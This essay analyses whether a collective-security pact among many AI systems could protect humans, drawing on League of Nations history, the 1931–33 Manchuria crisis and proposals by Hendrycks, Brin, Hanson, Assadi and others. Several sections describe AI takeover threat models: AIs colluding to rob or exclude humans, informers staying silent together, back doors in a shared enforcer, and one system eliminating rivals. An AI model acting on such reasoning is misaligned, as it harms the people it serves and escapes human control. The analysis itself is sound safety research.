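# Collective Security Pacts as a Model for Protecting Humans Among Many AI Systems

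## What collective security is, and why members may not enforce it

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members of a group, usually states, promise to act together against any violator, including one of their own. The League of Nations, founded in January 1920, was the first large attempt to keep the peace this way, and the United Nations adopted the principle in a changed form in 1945. The founders of both hoped that the prospect of united opposition from the rest of the world would deter governments from invading their neighbours.

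A more recent proposal applies the idea to artificial intelligence. The future may be multipolar, with many powerful AI systems and none able to dominate the rest. Those systems might bind themselves to respond jointly to any violation against humans, and the prospect of that response might deter a system that would otherwise harm people. Such a pact would face the same problem as the League. A guarantor, meaning a party that has promised to act if someone attacks the protected party, bears the burden of acting, while much of the benefit goes to others. It can make the promise easily when the pact is signed, but may not have enough reason to keep it when an attack comes.

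### Alliances, balances and world government

In an alliance for collective defence, members promise to defend one another against outsiders, usually with a particular outsider in mind. Collective security also covers attacks from within the group, and it names no enemy in advance. The American political scientist Inis L. Claude Jr. emphasised this point in his essay "Collective Security as an Approach to Peace". Reading notes on the essay, which peixian posted as *Claude*, describe both aggressor and victim as anonymous until the attack comes. A member therefore makes a commitment that may require it to oppose a friend on behalf of a stranger.

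In a balance of power, each state watches its own position and opposes whichever rival looks likely to dominate, which requires no promise to the others. Weak states are protected only when their destruction would make one of the strong states too powerful, so a small state can disappear while the balance among the large ones holds. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves in the late eighteenth century, partly because they reasoned that matching shares would preserve the balance between them.

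Claude, in peixian's notes, put collective security halfway between anarchy and world government. Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* also puts it in the middle, but on a different scale. There it is more ambitious than a temporary alliance and less intrusive than a security community, which is a group of states among whom war has become almost unthinkable. A single world enforcer would have its own force, so it would not need to persuade members to contribute theirs. In the AI case, that enforcer would be one system strong enough to restrain all the others, and nobody would be able to restrain it.

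### The pact among AI systems

The pact's members are AI systems that can act on their own and have enough computing power, money or machinery to hurt one another. No member can defeat all the others combined. The pact protects humanity, including people whom no member serves. Defining a single member is harder than it is with states, because one model can run as thousands of copies, and a promise is of little use unless whatever made it can keep it as a unit.

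A violation is an act by any AI system, inside or outside the pact, that kills people, takes their property by force or fraud, or strips them of control over their own governments. The trigger is the event that obliges guarantors to act, together with the procedure for establishing it. If the trigger covered only killing, everyone would recognise it, but a careful attacker could do a great deal of damage without setting it off. If it covered every injury to human interests, members would argue over each case. In response to a violation, members first share warnings, then refuse the violator trade and computing power, and finally disable it by force.

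Humans fit awkwardly into this scheme. In a league of states, the protected party is also a member. Ethiopia joined the League in 1923, had one vote in its Assembly, as Italy did, and owed the other members the same protection it hoped to get from them. Rescuing a fellow member is then something like buying insurance, since the rescuer may need rescue next. A powerful AI system has no reason to expect that it will ever be in a human's position. Humans have things to trade while they own the data centres and run the power grid, but the pact matters most once they no longer do, and then they may have nothing to offer in return.

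From 1920 until it joined the League of Nations in September 1926, Germany owed obligations under the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, to states that owed it none in return, according to the notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. Humans would be in the opposite position, with protection but no duties. But Germany had lost a war and signed under pressure, and nothing comparable would hold the AI systems to their obligations.

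### The Covenant's machinery

The Covenant promised protection in four articles that do not fit together neatly. Under Article 10, the broadest, members undertook to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. If aggression came, the Council, a small body of the great powers and a few elected states, would "advise upon the means" of fulfilling this obligation, but it could do no more. President Woodrow Wilson, who had championed the League, told American senators in 1919 that the obligation was "binding in conscience only, not in law".

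Article 11 declared any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League, and it obliged the Secretary-General to summon the Council as soon as any member asked. The article left open what the Council should then do, beyond something "wise and effectual". Under the general rule of Article 5, decisions still needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. An accused state that was represented there could therefore block a decision about itself, as Japan did over Manchuria in 1931.

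Article 15, which covered disputes not submitted to arbitration or a court, did exclude the parties' own votes. The Council would try to settle the dispute and publish a report if it failed. If every Council member except the parties agreed to the report, League members promised not to go to war with a party that complied with it. Otherwise, League members kept the right to take whatever action they thought "necessary for the maintenance of right and justice", which allowed war once the three-month delay in Article 12 had ended. If a party claimed that the dispute lay solely within its domestic jurisdiction and the Council agreed, the Council could make no recommendation. An AI system accused of mistreating people who live or work under its control would have reason to invoke such a clause.

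Article 16 covered enforcement. A member that went to war in disregard of Articles 12, 13 or 15 thereby committed "an act of war against all other Members of the League", and the others undertook to cut off its trade, finance and personal contacts "immediately". The Council had to recommend what forces each government should contribute. Members also agreed to support one another to limit the losses from sanctions, which was sensible because an aggressor's neighbours and trading partners lose far more than distant states do. Article 16 was narrower than the promise in Article 10, because it applied only to war in breach of the Covenant's procedures and not to all aggression.

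Article 16, as written, looks close to automatic. The League's Assembly, in which every member had a vote, made it much less so in the autumn of 1921 by adopting nineteen resolutions on how to apply it. *Economic Sanctions and International Security* describes them as "interpretative and qualifying". The full text is in Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, a page from New Zealand's *Evening Post* of December 1935. Under the third resolution, a breach did not create a state of war and only entitled other members to declare one. The fourth made it "the duty of each member of the League to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. Under the same resolution, members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty, but those duties were weak because they began only when the member itself agreed that there had been a breach.

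Under the other resolutions, the Council could similarly send members its opinion that a state was guilty and invite them to act, recommend a starting date and a joint plan, and let particular states postpone their share of the sanctions where that would help the common plan or reduce their losses. The Assembly intended these resolutions as a stopgap until amendments to Article 16 came into force. One amendment would have made the Council responsible for saying whether a breach had taken place, without counting the votes of the accused state or its victim. According to the US State Department's notes, that amendment remained pending ratification, and the stopgap still governed in 1935.

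Contemporaries saw the weakness. According to a text from the League's years, which Derechos reproduces in *Defining International Aggression*, the guarantees were "left indefinite in their principle and uncertain in their application", and the unanimity rule weakened them further. States that felt threatened could not base their plans on such help.

### Six systems, one attacker

Leaving each member to judge for itself is a bigger problem because a member may sincerely want the violator stopped but prefer that others do it. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from joint enforcement while leaving others to bear the burden.

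The following illustration uses invented numbers. There are six AI systems of equal strength, and one attacks humans. Any three of the other five, acting together, can stop it; two cannot. Acting costs a system 2, whether or not the effort succeeds. Success is worth *b* to each of the five, including those that did nothing, perhaps because each prefers a world where attacks on humans fail. Each system chooses without knowing what the rest will do. Its payoff depends on how many of the other four act:

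| Others who act | Act (b = 3) | Hold back (b = 3) | Act (b = 1.4) | Hold back (b = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

A system gains from acting only in the middle row, where its own effort turns failure into success. If *b* = 3 and the systems make definite choices rather than randomising, there are two stable outcomes. In one, exactly three systems act. None of the three wants to drop out, because the effort would then fail, and neither of the other two wants to join, because it would lose 2 without changing the result. In the other, nobody acts, because a lone volunteer would also lose 2 and change nothing. Both outcomes are possible even if every system sincerely wants the attack stopped.

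Which outcome the group reaches depends on what the systems expect of one another. Acting is worthwhile for a system only if it thinks its chance of being the decisive third is more than two in three (the loss of 2 from acting divided by the benefit of 3). That is a high threshold, since if each of the other four were as likely to act as not, the chance that exactly two of them would act is 37.5%. Even without enforcement, a pact could help a good deal just by naming in advance the three systems whose turn it is to act.

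With *b* = 1.4, naming them does not help. Even the decisive third system would lose 2 by acting and gain only 1.4, so holding back is better in every row and nobody acts. Yet the five together would gain 7 from enforcement and give up only 6, so every member could truthfully say that the group should stop the attacker even though none would help.

Suppose that the attacker gains 10 if no one stops it and loses 30 if the others do. If it thinks the chance of enforcement is *p*, it expects 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*, so it attacks when *p* is below 25%. Deterring the attacker therefore takes less confidence in enforcement than persuading the guarantors to act. If the attacker believes that each of the five guarantors will act independently with a probability of about 36%, the chance that three or more do so is already 25%, which is enough to make it hesitate. None of the five would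 find it worthwhile to act at those odds. A pact might therefore deter attacks for years because attackers are unsure whether it will be enforced, and then fail the first time one of them attacks.

The table also leaves out any concern a system might have about gaining less than others. When three systems act at *b* = 3, each ends with 1 and each of the two bystanders with 3. Mearsheimer (1994–95), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that states care about such gaps as well as about their own gains, because a rival can turn an advantage in wealth into military advantage. A system with the same worry would hesitate to join an enforcement that left it better off than before but weaker than its neighbours. Duncan Snidal, whose work Mearsheimer was criticising, argued that with many powers of roughly equal strength, each can find partners against a threat and so need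 worry less about who gains more. Mearsheimer answered that multipolar systems in history have usually had only five or six great powers, often unequal ones. He also stressed that betrayal is more dangerous in military affairs than in trade. A system that acts and finds itself alone loses 2 in the illustration, but in a real conflict it might not survive.

### Punishing the members who stand aside

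One remedy is to penalise any guarantor that fails to act. At *b* = 1.4, a fine above 0.6 would be enough to persuade a system to act if it knew it was the decisive third participant. A fine above 2 would make acting the better choice whatever the others did, but all five would then act, at a total cost of 10 for a benefit of 7.

But somebody has to collect the fine, which means confronting a powerful system that has attacked nobody, perhaps while the original attacker is still at large. Everyone benefits from a pact whose members take their promises seriously, but the burden of enforcing it falls on the collectors. Each member therefore wants the rule enforced but would prefer that someone else do it, a problem known as second-order free-riding. Adding a rule to punish those who fail to punish doesn't solve this, because that rule needs enforcers too.

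The Covenant shows how weak such a penalty can be. It let the Council expel a member that had "violated any covenant of the League", but only if every other member represented on the Council agreed. The League used this power once, expelling the Soviet Union in December 1939 after the invasion of Finland. It never expelled a member for failing to help enforce the Covenant. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* attributes the difficulty to sovereignty itself, because a state cannot fully bind itself to act in a hypothetical future case, especially when acting risks war.

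The regress may be avoidable in some settings. Punishment can require little sacrifice, as when members stop trading with a shirker they can easily do without. The punishers can even gain from it if they share something the shirker forfeits. And if all the members believe that punishment will follow, they may never have to carry it out. A pact that protected its AI members from one another as well as protecting humans would at least give each of them something to lose by expulsion. But none of these devices can make members willing to sacrifice anything for enforcement if none of them already is. At some level, at least one party must find enforcement worth the sacrifice or have given up beforehand the ability to refuse.

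### Seven conditions

Several scholars have tried to say when members will in fact enforce. Claude's requirements, in peixian's notes, fall into a subjective group, about what governments believe and are willing to give up, and an objective one, about power and membership. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of his generation, set out three prerequisites in 1948. Charles and Clifford Kupchan, who were far more hopeful about the idea, gave conditions of their own in a 1991 article on the future of Europe. Their lists overlap, and together with the Covenant's machinery they yield seven conditions:

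1. The violation is recognisable. Members can tell that one has occurred and who committed it, soon enough for the answer to matter.
2. Members are impartial. They will act against a friend or a trading partner as readily as against a rival, and for a victim they do not care about.
3. Power is dispersed. Claude wanted several great powers of about equal strength. For the Kupchans, no state could be so strong that the others together could not overpower it, and Morgenthau asked for a force greatly in excess of anything an aggressor could assemble.
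4. Membership is near-universal. Any power may turn aggressor, and one left outside can keep the violator supplied. The 1921 resolutions had to call for "efforts" to win the cooperation of non-members, which the League could not command.
5. Members feel a common stake. They believe that an attack anywhere threatens the order they all live in. Morgenthau and the Kupchans both added that they must broadly agree on what that order should be.
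6. Members are willing to pay. Morgenthau put this as a readiness to subordinate conflicting interests to the common defence. Claude thought that it asked a great deal of statesmen, who would have to give up some control of their armed forces and follow a rulebook against their instincts.
7. The decision procedure is quick. The accused cannot block it, and it reaches a result before the violator has secured what it came for. This condition owes more to the Covenant's defects than to the theorists.

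The sceptic Earl Ravenal, whom Lagon quotes in *The Illusions of Collective Security*, thought that the appearance of collective security depends on the aftermath of a great war, when the victors briefly agree and have labelled the losers as the aggressors. On that view, the first and fifth conditions result from victory and fade with it. Ravenal may be too pessimistic, but the members of a pact among AI systems would have no shared victory to start from and would need another source for their common stake.

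Two of the conditions also conflict. Dispersed power lets the other members beat any attacker, but it also means that no guarantor is indispensable, so each can assume that the others will manage without it. A member with half the total strength may well find enforcement in its own interest, but the remaining members would be unable to stop that member if it became the attacker.

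## Proposals that AI systems should police one another, and the main objection

Several writers have proposed that AI systems should restrain one another. None of them assumes that every system will care about humans, so each has to give the systems some other reason to restrain one another.

### A league against tyrants

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selfish AI agents will gain most of the influence over many generations of copying and replacement. Companies and armies will keep whichever agents perform best, and an agent that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will. One of his remedies is a group of cooperating AIs that acts against any agent that tries to exploit the rest. He calls it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. It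 would also represent the humans who consent to it.

The model comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the others. Boehm argued that humans often avoid this because weaker people combine against anyone who tries to rule them, and he called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons make this easier, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one.

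Members of such a group act because a tyrant would rule them too. This gives them a strong reason to fight an AI that is seizing power, but a much weaker one to fight an AI that defrauds human pensioners and leaves other AIs alone. Humans could count on the group's protection only when an attack on them was also a step towards dominating the group's AI members.

Hendrycks's description also fits two different institutions. The people Boehm describes kept their weapons and acted together when someone overreached, which is close to collective security. Hobbes's subjects gave up their power to a sovereign. Hendrycks likewise has the AIs delegate their power in exchange for protection and order, which would create a central enforcer instead of a pact.

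Hendrycks concedes that the Leviathan is useless if one agent is stronger than all the rest combined, and he notes that power, like wealth, often concentrates at the top. AIs may have few vulnerabilities for others to exploit, so there may be no equivalent of the pistol. The arrangement also replaces the danger from a single agent with systemic risks, and if AIs that had learned to cooperate turned on humans together, the result would be catastrophic. Hendrycks therefore wants the Leviathan to depend on humans, but admits that humans have little to offer advanced AIs. Designers could build AIs that need human wellbeing to function, but AIs would be more efficient without that need, so he expects selection to eventually favor AIs that get around it.

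The same selection pressure could undermine the policing. An AI that uses resources to restrain others has less left for its own growth than one that leaves the policing to others. If selection works as Hendrycks says, it should favour the free-riders unless something rewards the AIs that do the work.

### Paying informers

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) proposes that the most powerful AIs be distinct individuals that others can hold accountable. They would earn memory, processing power or other resources by exposing their rivals' faults, which he calls "tattling". Those that grew while behaving well could also reproduce by splitting into smaller entities that would go on competing fairly. Brin complains that people imagine AI only as a corporation's slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or one merged mind like Skynet, the hostile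 computer in the *Terminator* films.

Brin's proposal would reward AIs with memory and processors for informing on one another, which gives each a selfish reason to watch the others. This would help a pact to recognise violations. It would help less once everyone knew who was guilty, because exposing a powerful AI does not stop it. Rivals would also gain from false accusations, so somebody would have to judge the accusations as well as control the rewards. Humans can do both while they own the data centres. Once they no longer do, whoever controls the rewards would have to be strong enough to deny resources to any AI, which would make it a central enforcer. The proposal rewards informers but does not commit the AIs to joint action.

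The informers might also agree to keep quiet, if they could gain more by robbing humans together than by denouncing one another. Brin expects cheating, and agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees. He answers that higher minds will see the benefits of fair competition and invent better ways to preserve it, and that at some point people must trust their children. This may be true, but it doesn't give any AI a reason to act.

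### Safety in numbers

Guarantors would be easier to find if some AIs cared about humans for their own sake. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, consider this possibility in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their example, each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that humanity's ruler will be friendly, but if a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side. They think humans would be safer among many systems, because they would have advocates and could join coalitions, as small states do. They hold this view tentatively, since rival superintelligences might fight long wars in which humans died as bystanders.

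But an advocate may be too weak to protect humans. Suppose again that one of six equal systems attacks humans, and that stopping it takes any three of the other five. If each of the five independently has a ten percent chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. The chance that three or more do is only 0.9%, much lower than the ten percent chance that a single ruling system would care. Adding more systems does not solve this, because the share that cares about humans settles near a tenth, still a minority. In this example, several systems are safer than one only if some of those that do not care about humans refrain from attacking or help stop the attack.

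There may also be only one system left. In the paper's simplest model, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second, which arrives later, prepares its defence as soon as it can. The first ends up alone if it can attack before the second's defence is ready. If the second arrives months later, while attacks and defences take days, it rarely survives. For one such set of illustrative guesses, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. Even if several systems survive, they promise humans nothing in the paper's account, so the protection it describes is closer to a balance of power than to collective security.

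### Why robots might keep the law

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason that does not require any AI to care about humans. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compared a future of vastly more capable robots to a country where one plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell there and do not need to share the inhabitants' values, but they do need the inhabitants to respect property. If the robots applied the same law to humans as to one another, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

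Readers kept raising the possibility that robots would exterminate humans, and Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that most societies could rob or kill some small group, such as retirees or everyone over 100, but don't. Organising the majority is costly, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once also makes it easier to repeat, which gives everyone more reason to fear being next. A group with many ties to the rest of society is even harder to attack, because it hears of the plan early, can retaliate, and has friends and trading partners who would lose if it were destroyed. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (April 2010), Hanson therefore recommended that humans and robots live intermingled and share the same institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

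*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument that closely resembles collective security. The post describes law as a commitment by everyone in a very large group to side with the weaker party whenever someone tries to dominate another. Anyone who wants to abandon the commitment must secretly recruit a majority, and the people they approach have good reason to report them because the others may punish silence, which is one way to deal with members who stand aside.

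As the post points out, the safety of the elderly is poor evidence that law protects them, because most people would not want to rob them anyway. A better test is how societies treat people whom the majority would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. The post's author believes these groups fare much better than they would without law, but had not looked into it extensively.

The most recent version comes from Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. His *The case for AI property rights* proposes that AIs should be able to own property and demand wages, so that they have something to lose if property becomes insecure. He says the other 49 American states could easily seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, but refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. As evidence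 of the harm caused by losing that trust, he cites Russia's economic collapse after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, as Assadi mentions, and the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who ran the factories and grew the food, so the collapse is weak evidence of what would happen if a group that produces nothing were robbed.

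Fear of being next also explains why an AI would refuse to join in plundering humans better than it explains why one would defend them. Refusing means giving up only a share of the loot, but stopping another AI may require fighting, so each AI is again tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts.

### The pact that leaves humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs could enforce laws among themselves and still rob humans. They doubt that there will be many comparable AIs, since one might dominate the rest, or several might build a joint successor. Even if distinct AIs did coexist and enforce property rights, they could exclude humans from those rights, much as humans have property rights but give other animals only the protections that suit human values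 and tastes. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's property alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not put up much of a fight.

An AI that robbed humans need not lose its reputation for honesty among other AIs either. Neighbours who see a man take eggs from his hens every morning do not conclude that he is a thief, because he can do this and still be honest with them.

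AIs may also have better evidence about one another than reputation. If they can inspect each other's minds, an AI can check directly whether another intends to cheat it, and has no need to consider how the other treats humans. If inspection proves difficult, two AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trust to represent them. Humans could not take part in such a deal, because they are unlikely to be able to design a trustworthy mind or to tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one.

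Yudkowsky and Soares think that a world in which superhuman AIs respect human ownership of nearly everything would be unstable. They finish by comparing it to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human inhabitants to obey them. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but few people would expect the arrangement to last.

A pact among AIs alone could arise without anyone planning to exclude humans. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein sketches how AIs might begin with labor strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool resources for shared research, and later fund police forces that protect ordinary AIs from rogue humans and rogue AIs. Such a scheme could work very well for its members, but it would subject humans to its rules as possible attackers and give them no claim to its protection.

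### When robbing humans would alarm other AIs

The dispute is largely about how much an AI endangers its own property by robbing humans. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs could seize the human share without losing anything and split it equally, each would multiply its wealth by 1/(1 − *h*). But if the precedent adds a probability *d* that an AI will later lose everything, joining in leaves it worse off on average when *d* is greater than *h*. If humans own 2% of all wealth, an added risk of 3% is enough to deter the AIs. If humans own 90%, the added risk must exceed 90%.

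Hanson's retirees and the city of mice therefore describe different situations. If humans own only a small part of a rich economy, they have little worth stealing. The dangerous period comes earlier, if AIs grow strong enough to take human property while humans still own most of the economy. A gradual transition in which AIs first earn substantial wealth would be safer, and Assadi's proposal depends on one. He says the usefulness of AI property rights depends on how fast AI takes off, and he gives a 5–10% chance to an explosion of self-improving software.

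Even a small *h* offers no protection if *d* is zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim. In his podcast interview with Assadi, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan (2026) raised a related objection. He suggested that AIs could exclude only those who produce nothing and keep everyone who does useful work. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete and will want to keep its savings. This reply works if the AIs see the event as a robbery of the unproductive, but an obsolete AI can feel quite safe if they see it as a robbery of humans. Filan also thought that engineers could probably upgrade AIs in ways that they could not upgrade people, in which case some AIs might never expect to become obsolete.

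The LessWrong post identifies the same weakness. A sharp boundary between humans and AIs makes it easier for plotters to expect support from their own side and to treat looting humans as a special case that wouldn't obviously lead to looting another group. The post suggests blurring the boundary with a vast range of robots and human–robot amalgams. Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would sharpen it, because all AIs would then share a grievance. Hendrycks, however, advises against giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread. His advice makes most sense while people still have that influence. But if they wait until they have lost it before granting rights, AIs will have had little time to acquire property they would fear losing.

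Shared institutions could raise *d*. If humans and AIs use the same property registry and courts, a court that cancels valid human titles shows AI owners that it might cancel theirs too. If humans have a separate system, AIs can abolish it without affecting their own. Joint ownership helps when the claims are hard to separate. For example, if humans and AIs own a power plant together and other AIs have made loans secured by it, seizing the plant would directly harm both the AI co-owners and the AI lenders. Company shares are easier to separate because the register lists each holder, and cancelling the human holdings would make the remaining shares more valuable.

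Trade gives AIs a more direct reason to leave humans alone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs could not credibly sign a single contract not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach would not survive to sue. They propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for injuries. The gains from billions of small exchanges would then make peace worth more than victory. That motive lasts only while humans have something to sell. They expect this to be longer than many people think, because even an AI that is better than humans at every task may gain by leaving some tasks to humans. Their proposal is not collective security, since each AI keeps the peace for the sake of its own trade and promises nothing about the conduct of others.

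Mind inspection would weaken most of these protections, because AIs that could verify one another's intentions would not need to worry about precedent. Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. If Assadi is right, AIs would still have to judge one another partly by past conduct. But these difficulties would be worse for humans, who would be least able to find a back door.

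Assadi also draws on the history of conquest, but some of his evidence supports the other side. The United States made treaties with the Cherokees, many of whom took up the settled farming that American policy encouraged. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the government removed the Cherokees anyway. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers off the land. He adds that the breach hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to take American offers seriously. But those who lost confidence were other potential victims. White Americans went on buying and selling land among themselves and had little reason to think they would be next.

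## Manchuria, 1931–33: a violation established too late

In 1931 about thirty million people, most of them Chinese, lived in Manchuria, in north-east China. Japan had a garrison there, known as the Kwantung Army. Japan had taken over Russia's lease and railway in the region in 1905, after defeating Russia in war. It kept guards along the South Manchuria Railway and ran the police, taxes and schools in a zone beside the line, which included parts of several cities. The garrison therefore had a legal reason to be near the Chinese troops it attacked, and it could present an invasion as protection of the railway.

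### The explosion and the October vote

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese soldiers set off a small explosive charge on the railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, causing little damage. The army blamed Chinese troops, attacked their barracks and took the city, all without authority from the government in Tokyo. Washington soon received the Japanese version. *The Minister in China (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* forwarded a message from the American consul general at Mukden. The Japanese consulate had told him that 400 Chinese soldiers had cut the line and 150 Japanese were fighting them. He thought it "obviously not a severe engagement".

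China appealed to the League on 21 September under Article 11, which let Japan, a permanent member of the Council, block a decision. China's representative asked for a neutral commission to go to Manchuria, but Japan objected. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, also advised against sending one, because he hoped Japan's civilian ministers would bring the army under control if foreigners did not inflame opinion against them.

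On 30 September the Council, with Japan's consent, noted Japan's promise to withdraw its troops into the railway zone "in proportion as" the safety of Japanese lives and property was assured. The promise had no deadline, and Japan could decide for itself whether its nationals were safe. As the army advanced, the fighting made Manchuria more dangerous, which gave Japan a reason to stay.

On 24 October, the Council tried to set a deadline for Japan's withdrawal. The draft resolution (League of Nations, 1931, *Official Journal*) called on Japan to complete its withdrawal before the Council met again on 16 November. It also called on China to protect Japanese residents in the evacuated territory, with representatives of other powers observing. Thirteen members voted for it and Japan voted against. According to *No Agreement*, a newspaper report of the meeting (Papers Past), the resolution had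 "no legal value" without unanimity.

In *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe*, Lester (1931), the Irish representative at Geneva, gave his government a more hopeful account. He thought that Japan had suffered "a heavy moral defeat" and that the League could already claim a substantial success, because it had prevented war and made a first-class power answer before the Council. He added that the Council would have to go further if Japan had not left by 16 November. Japanese troops occupied Tsitsihar, in northern Manchuria, on 19 November.

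### The Lytton Commission

Japan proposed a commission of inquiry on 21 November, and the Council agreed to one on 10 December. In September, China had asked for neutral observers to secure a prompt withdrawal, but the new commission was to study the whole relationship between the two countries. According to the commission's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese document collection *李顿调查团档案文献集*, the commissioners could not interfere with either side's military arrangements, and Japan accepted the resolution on the understanding that its troops could still act against "bandits and lawless elements". By agreeing to an investigation, Japan gained time without stopping its advance.

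The five commissioners came from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States. Lord Lytton, the British member and a former governor of Bengal, chaired the commission. The Council approved the members on 14 January 1932, and the Europeans sailed on 3 February. They travelled through New York because, according to *Itinerary of the Commission*, Japan told them that Chinese bandits had destroyed the faster railway route through Siberia. After meetings in Japan and China, the commissioners reached Manchuria on about 20 April, seven months after the explosion.

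The commissioners then had to gather evidence in territory that the accused army controlled. Japanese officials had tried to keep out Wellington Koo, the Chinese diplomat attached to the commission, but Lytton refused to go without him. Japan supplied most of the transport and much of the protection. Lytton wrote to his wife from Mukden that "we are treated practically as prisoners". The commissioners still interviewed many people privately and collected about 1,550 letters in Chinese, which Japan later dismissed as of dubious origin.

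The commissioners finished drafting their report on 4 September 1932, and League members received it on 1 October. The report accepted that both countries had legitimate grievances but rejected Japan's main defence. Time's *Five Wise Westerners* quotes the finding that the operations on the first night "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defense". The commissioners also concluded that the state of Manchukuo, which Japanese officials had organised under China's former emperor Puyi, did not come from a genuine independence movement.

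The commissioners did not say who had set off the explosion. All five privately believed Japan was responsible, but the French member, General Claudel, insisted that the report should not call it the aggressor. The finding on self-defence did not depend on who was responsible. The commissioners noted that the damage had not prevented a southbound train from reaching Mukden on time, so even real Chinese sabotage could not have justified seizing the city. The Library of Congress's catalogue entry for the Lytton Commission's *Situation in Manchuria* still wrongly attributes the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists".

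### Seventeen months

Japan's army advanced after almost every step the League took:

| At the League | In Manchuria |
|---|---|
| 30 September 1931: the Council notes Japan's promise to withdraw | 8 October: Japanese aircraft bomb Chinchow |
| 24 October: thirteen Council members ask for withdrawal by 16 November | 19 November: Japanese troops occupy Tsitsihar |
| 10 December: the Council agrees to send a commission | 3 January 1932: Japanese troops take Chinchow |
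| 14 January 1932: the Council approves the commissioners | Early February: Japanese troops take Harbin; 1 March: Manchukuo is founded |
| 1 October: members receive the report | Japan has already recognised Manchukuo, on 15 September |
| 24 February 1933: the Assembly adopts its findings | Early March: Japanese troops complete the conquest of Jehol |

The report arrived just over a year after the attack, and the Assembly's finding came 17 months after it. Japan had captured the main cities within five months, and it founded Manchukuo seven weeks before the commissioners arrived to investigate. A finding in October 1931 would have required Japan to withdraw its army to its barracks along a railway. By 1933, Japan would also have had to abandon the government it had set up, a mutual defence treaty and an administration full of its own officials.

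Such a delay can make guarantors less willing to act. In the earlier illustration with six AI systems, a guarantor that values success at 3 will give up 2 to be the decisive third participant. If the violator uses the delay to strengthen its position, so that participating means giving up 4, the same guarantor will hold back, even though it is now certain who is guilty.

On 29 January 1932 China had also invoked Article 15, under which the parties' votes did not count, and it then had the dispute moved to the Assembly. This ended Japan's procedural power to block a decision. Japan circulated a chapter-by-chapter reply to the commission, the League of Nations' *Observations of the Japanese Government on the Report of the Commission* (1932), and continued to argue that only the state concerned could judge when self-defence was necessary.

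The Assembly voted 42 to 1 on 24 February 1933, with Siam abstaining. Papers Past's *League Condemns Japan* describes the Japanese delegates leaving the chamber. On 27 March, Japan gave notice that it would withdraw from the League. Time's *Crushing Verdict* reports that during the debate the Lithuanian foreign minister reminded the delegates of Vilna, which a Polish general had seized from Lithuania in 1920. The League had acted boldly at first but then let the matter drop, and Poland still held the city.

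### Why nobody imposed sanctions

Article 16 covered only war in breach of the Covenant, and neither Japan nor China had declared war. The Assembly found that Japanese troops had forcibly seized a large part of Chinese territory, but said this was not a simple case of one country invading another, because Japan had unusual rights in Manchuria. It recommended that Japan withdraw and the two countries negotiate, but avoided saying that Japan had resorted to war. Governments that didn't want to impose sanctions could therefore accept every fact in the Assembly's report and still deny that they had a duty to do so.

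Most governments also had strong reasons to avoid sanctions. Britain would have had to supply much of the naval force if Japan responded with an attack, but its main fleet was in European waters and its base at Singapore was unfinished. Hong Kong and the large British investments at Shanghai were within Japan's reach. Britain was also in a financial crisis and left the gold standard on 21 September 1931, the day China appealed to the League. Few governments wanted to give up trade during the Depression.

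The United States bought most of Japan's exported silk, so an embargo without American support would have been weak. President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions. The United States was not a member of the League, though an American sat with the Council in October 1931 over Japan's objections. The Soviet Union, which bordered Manchuria, was also outside the League and refused to join the committee that the Assembly set up to follow the dispute.

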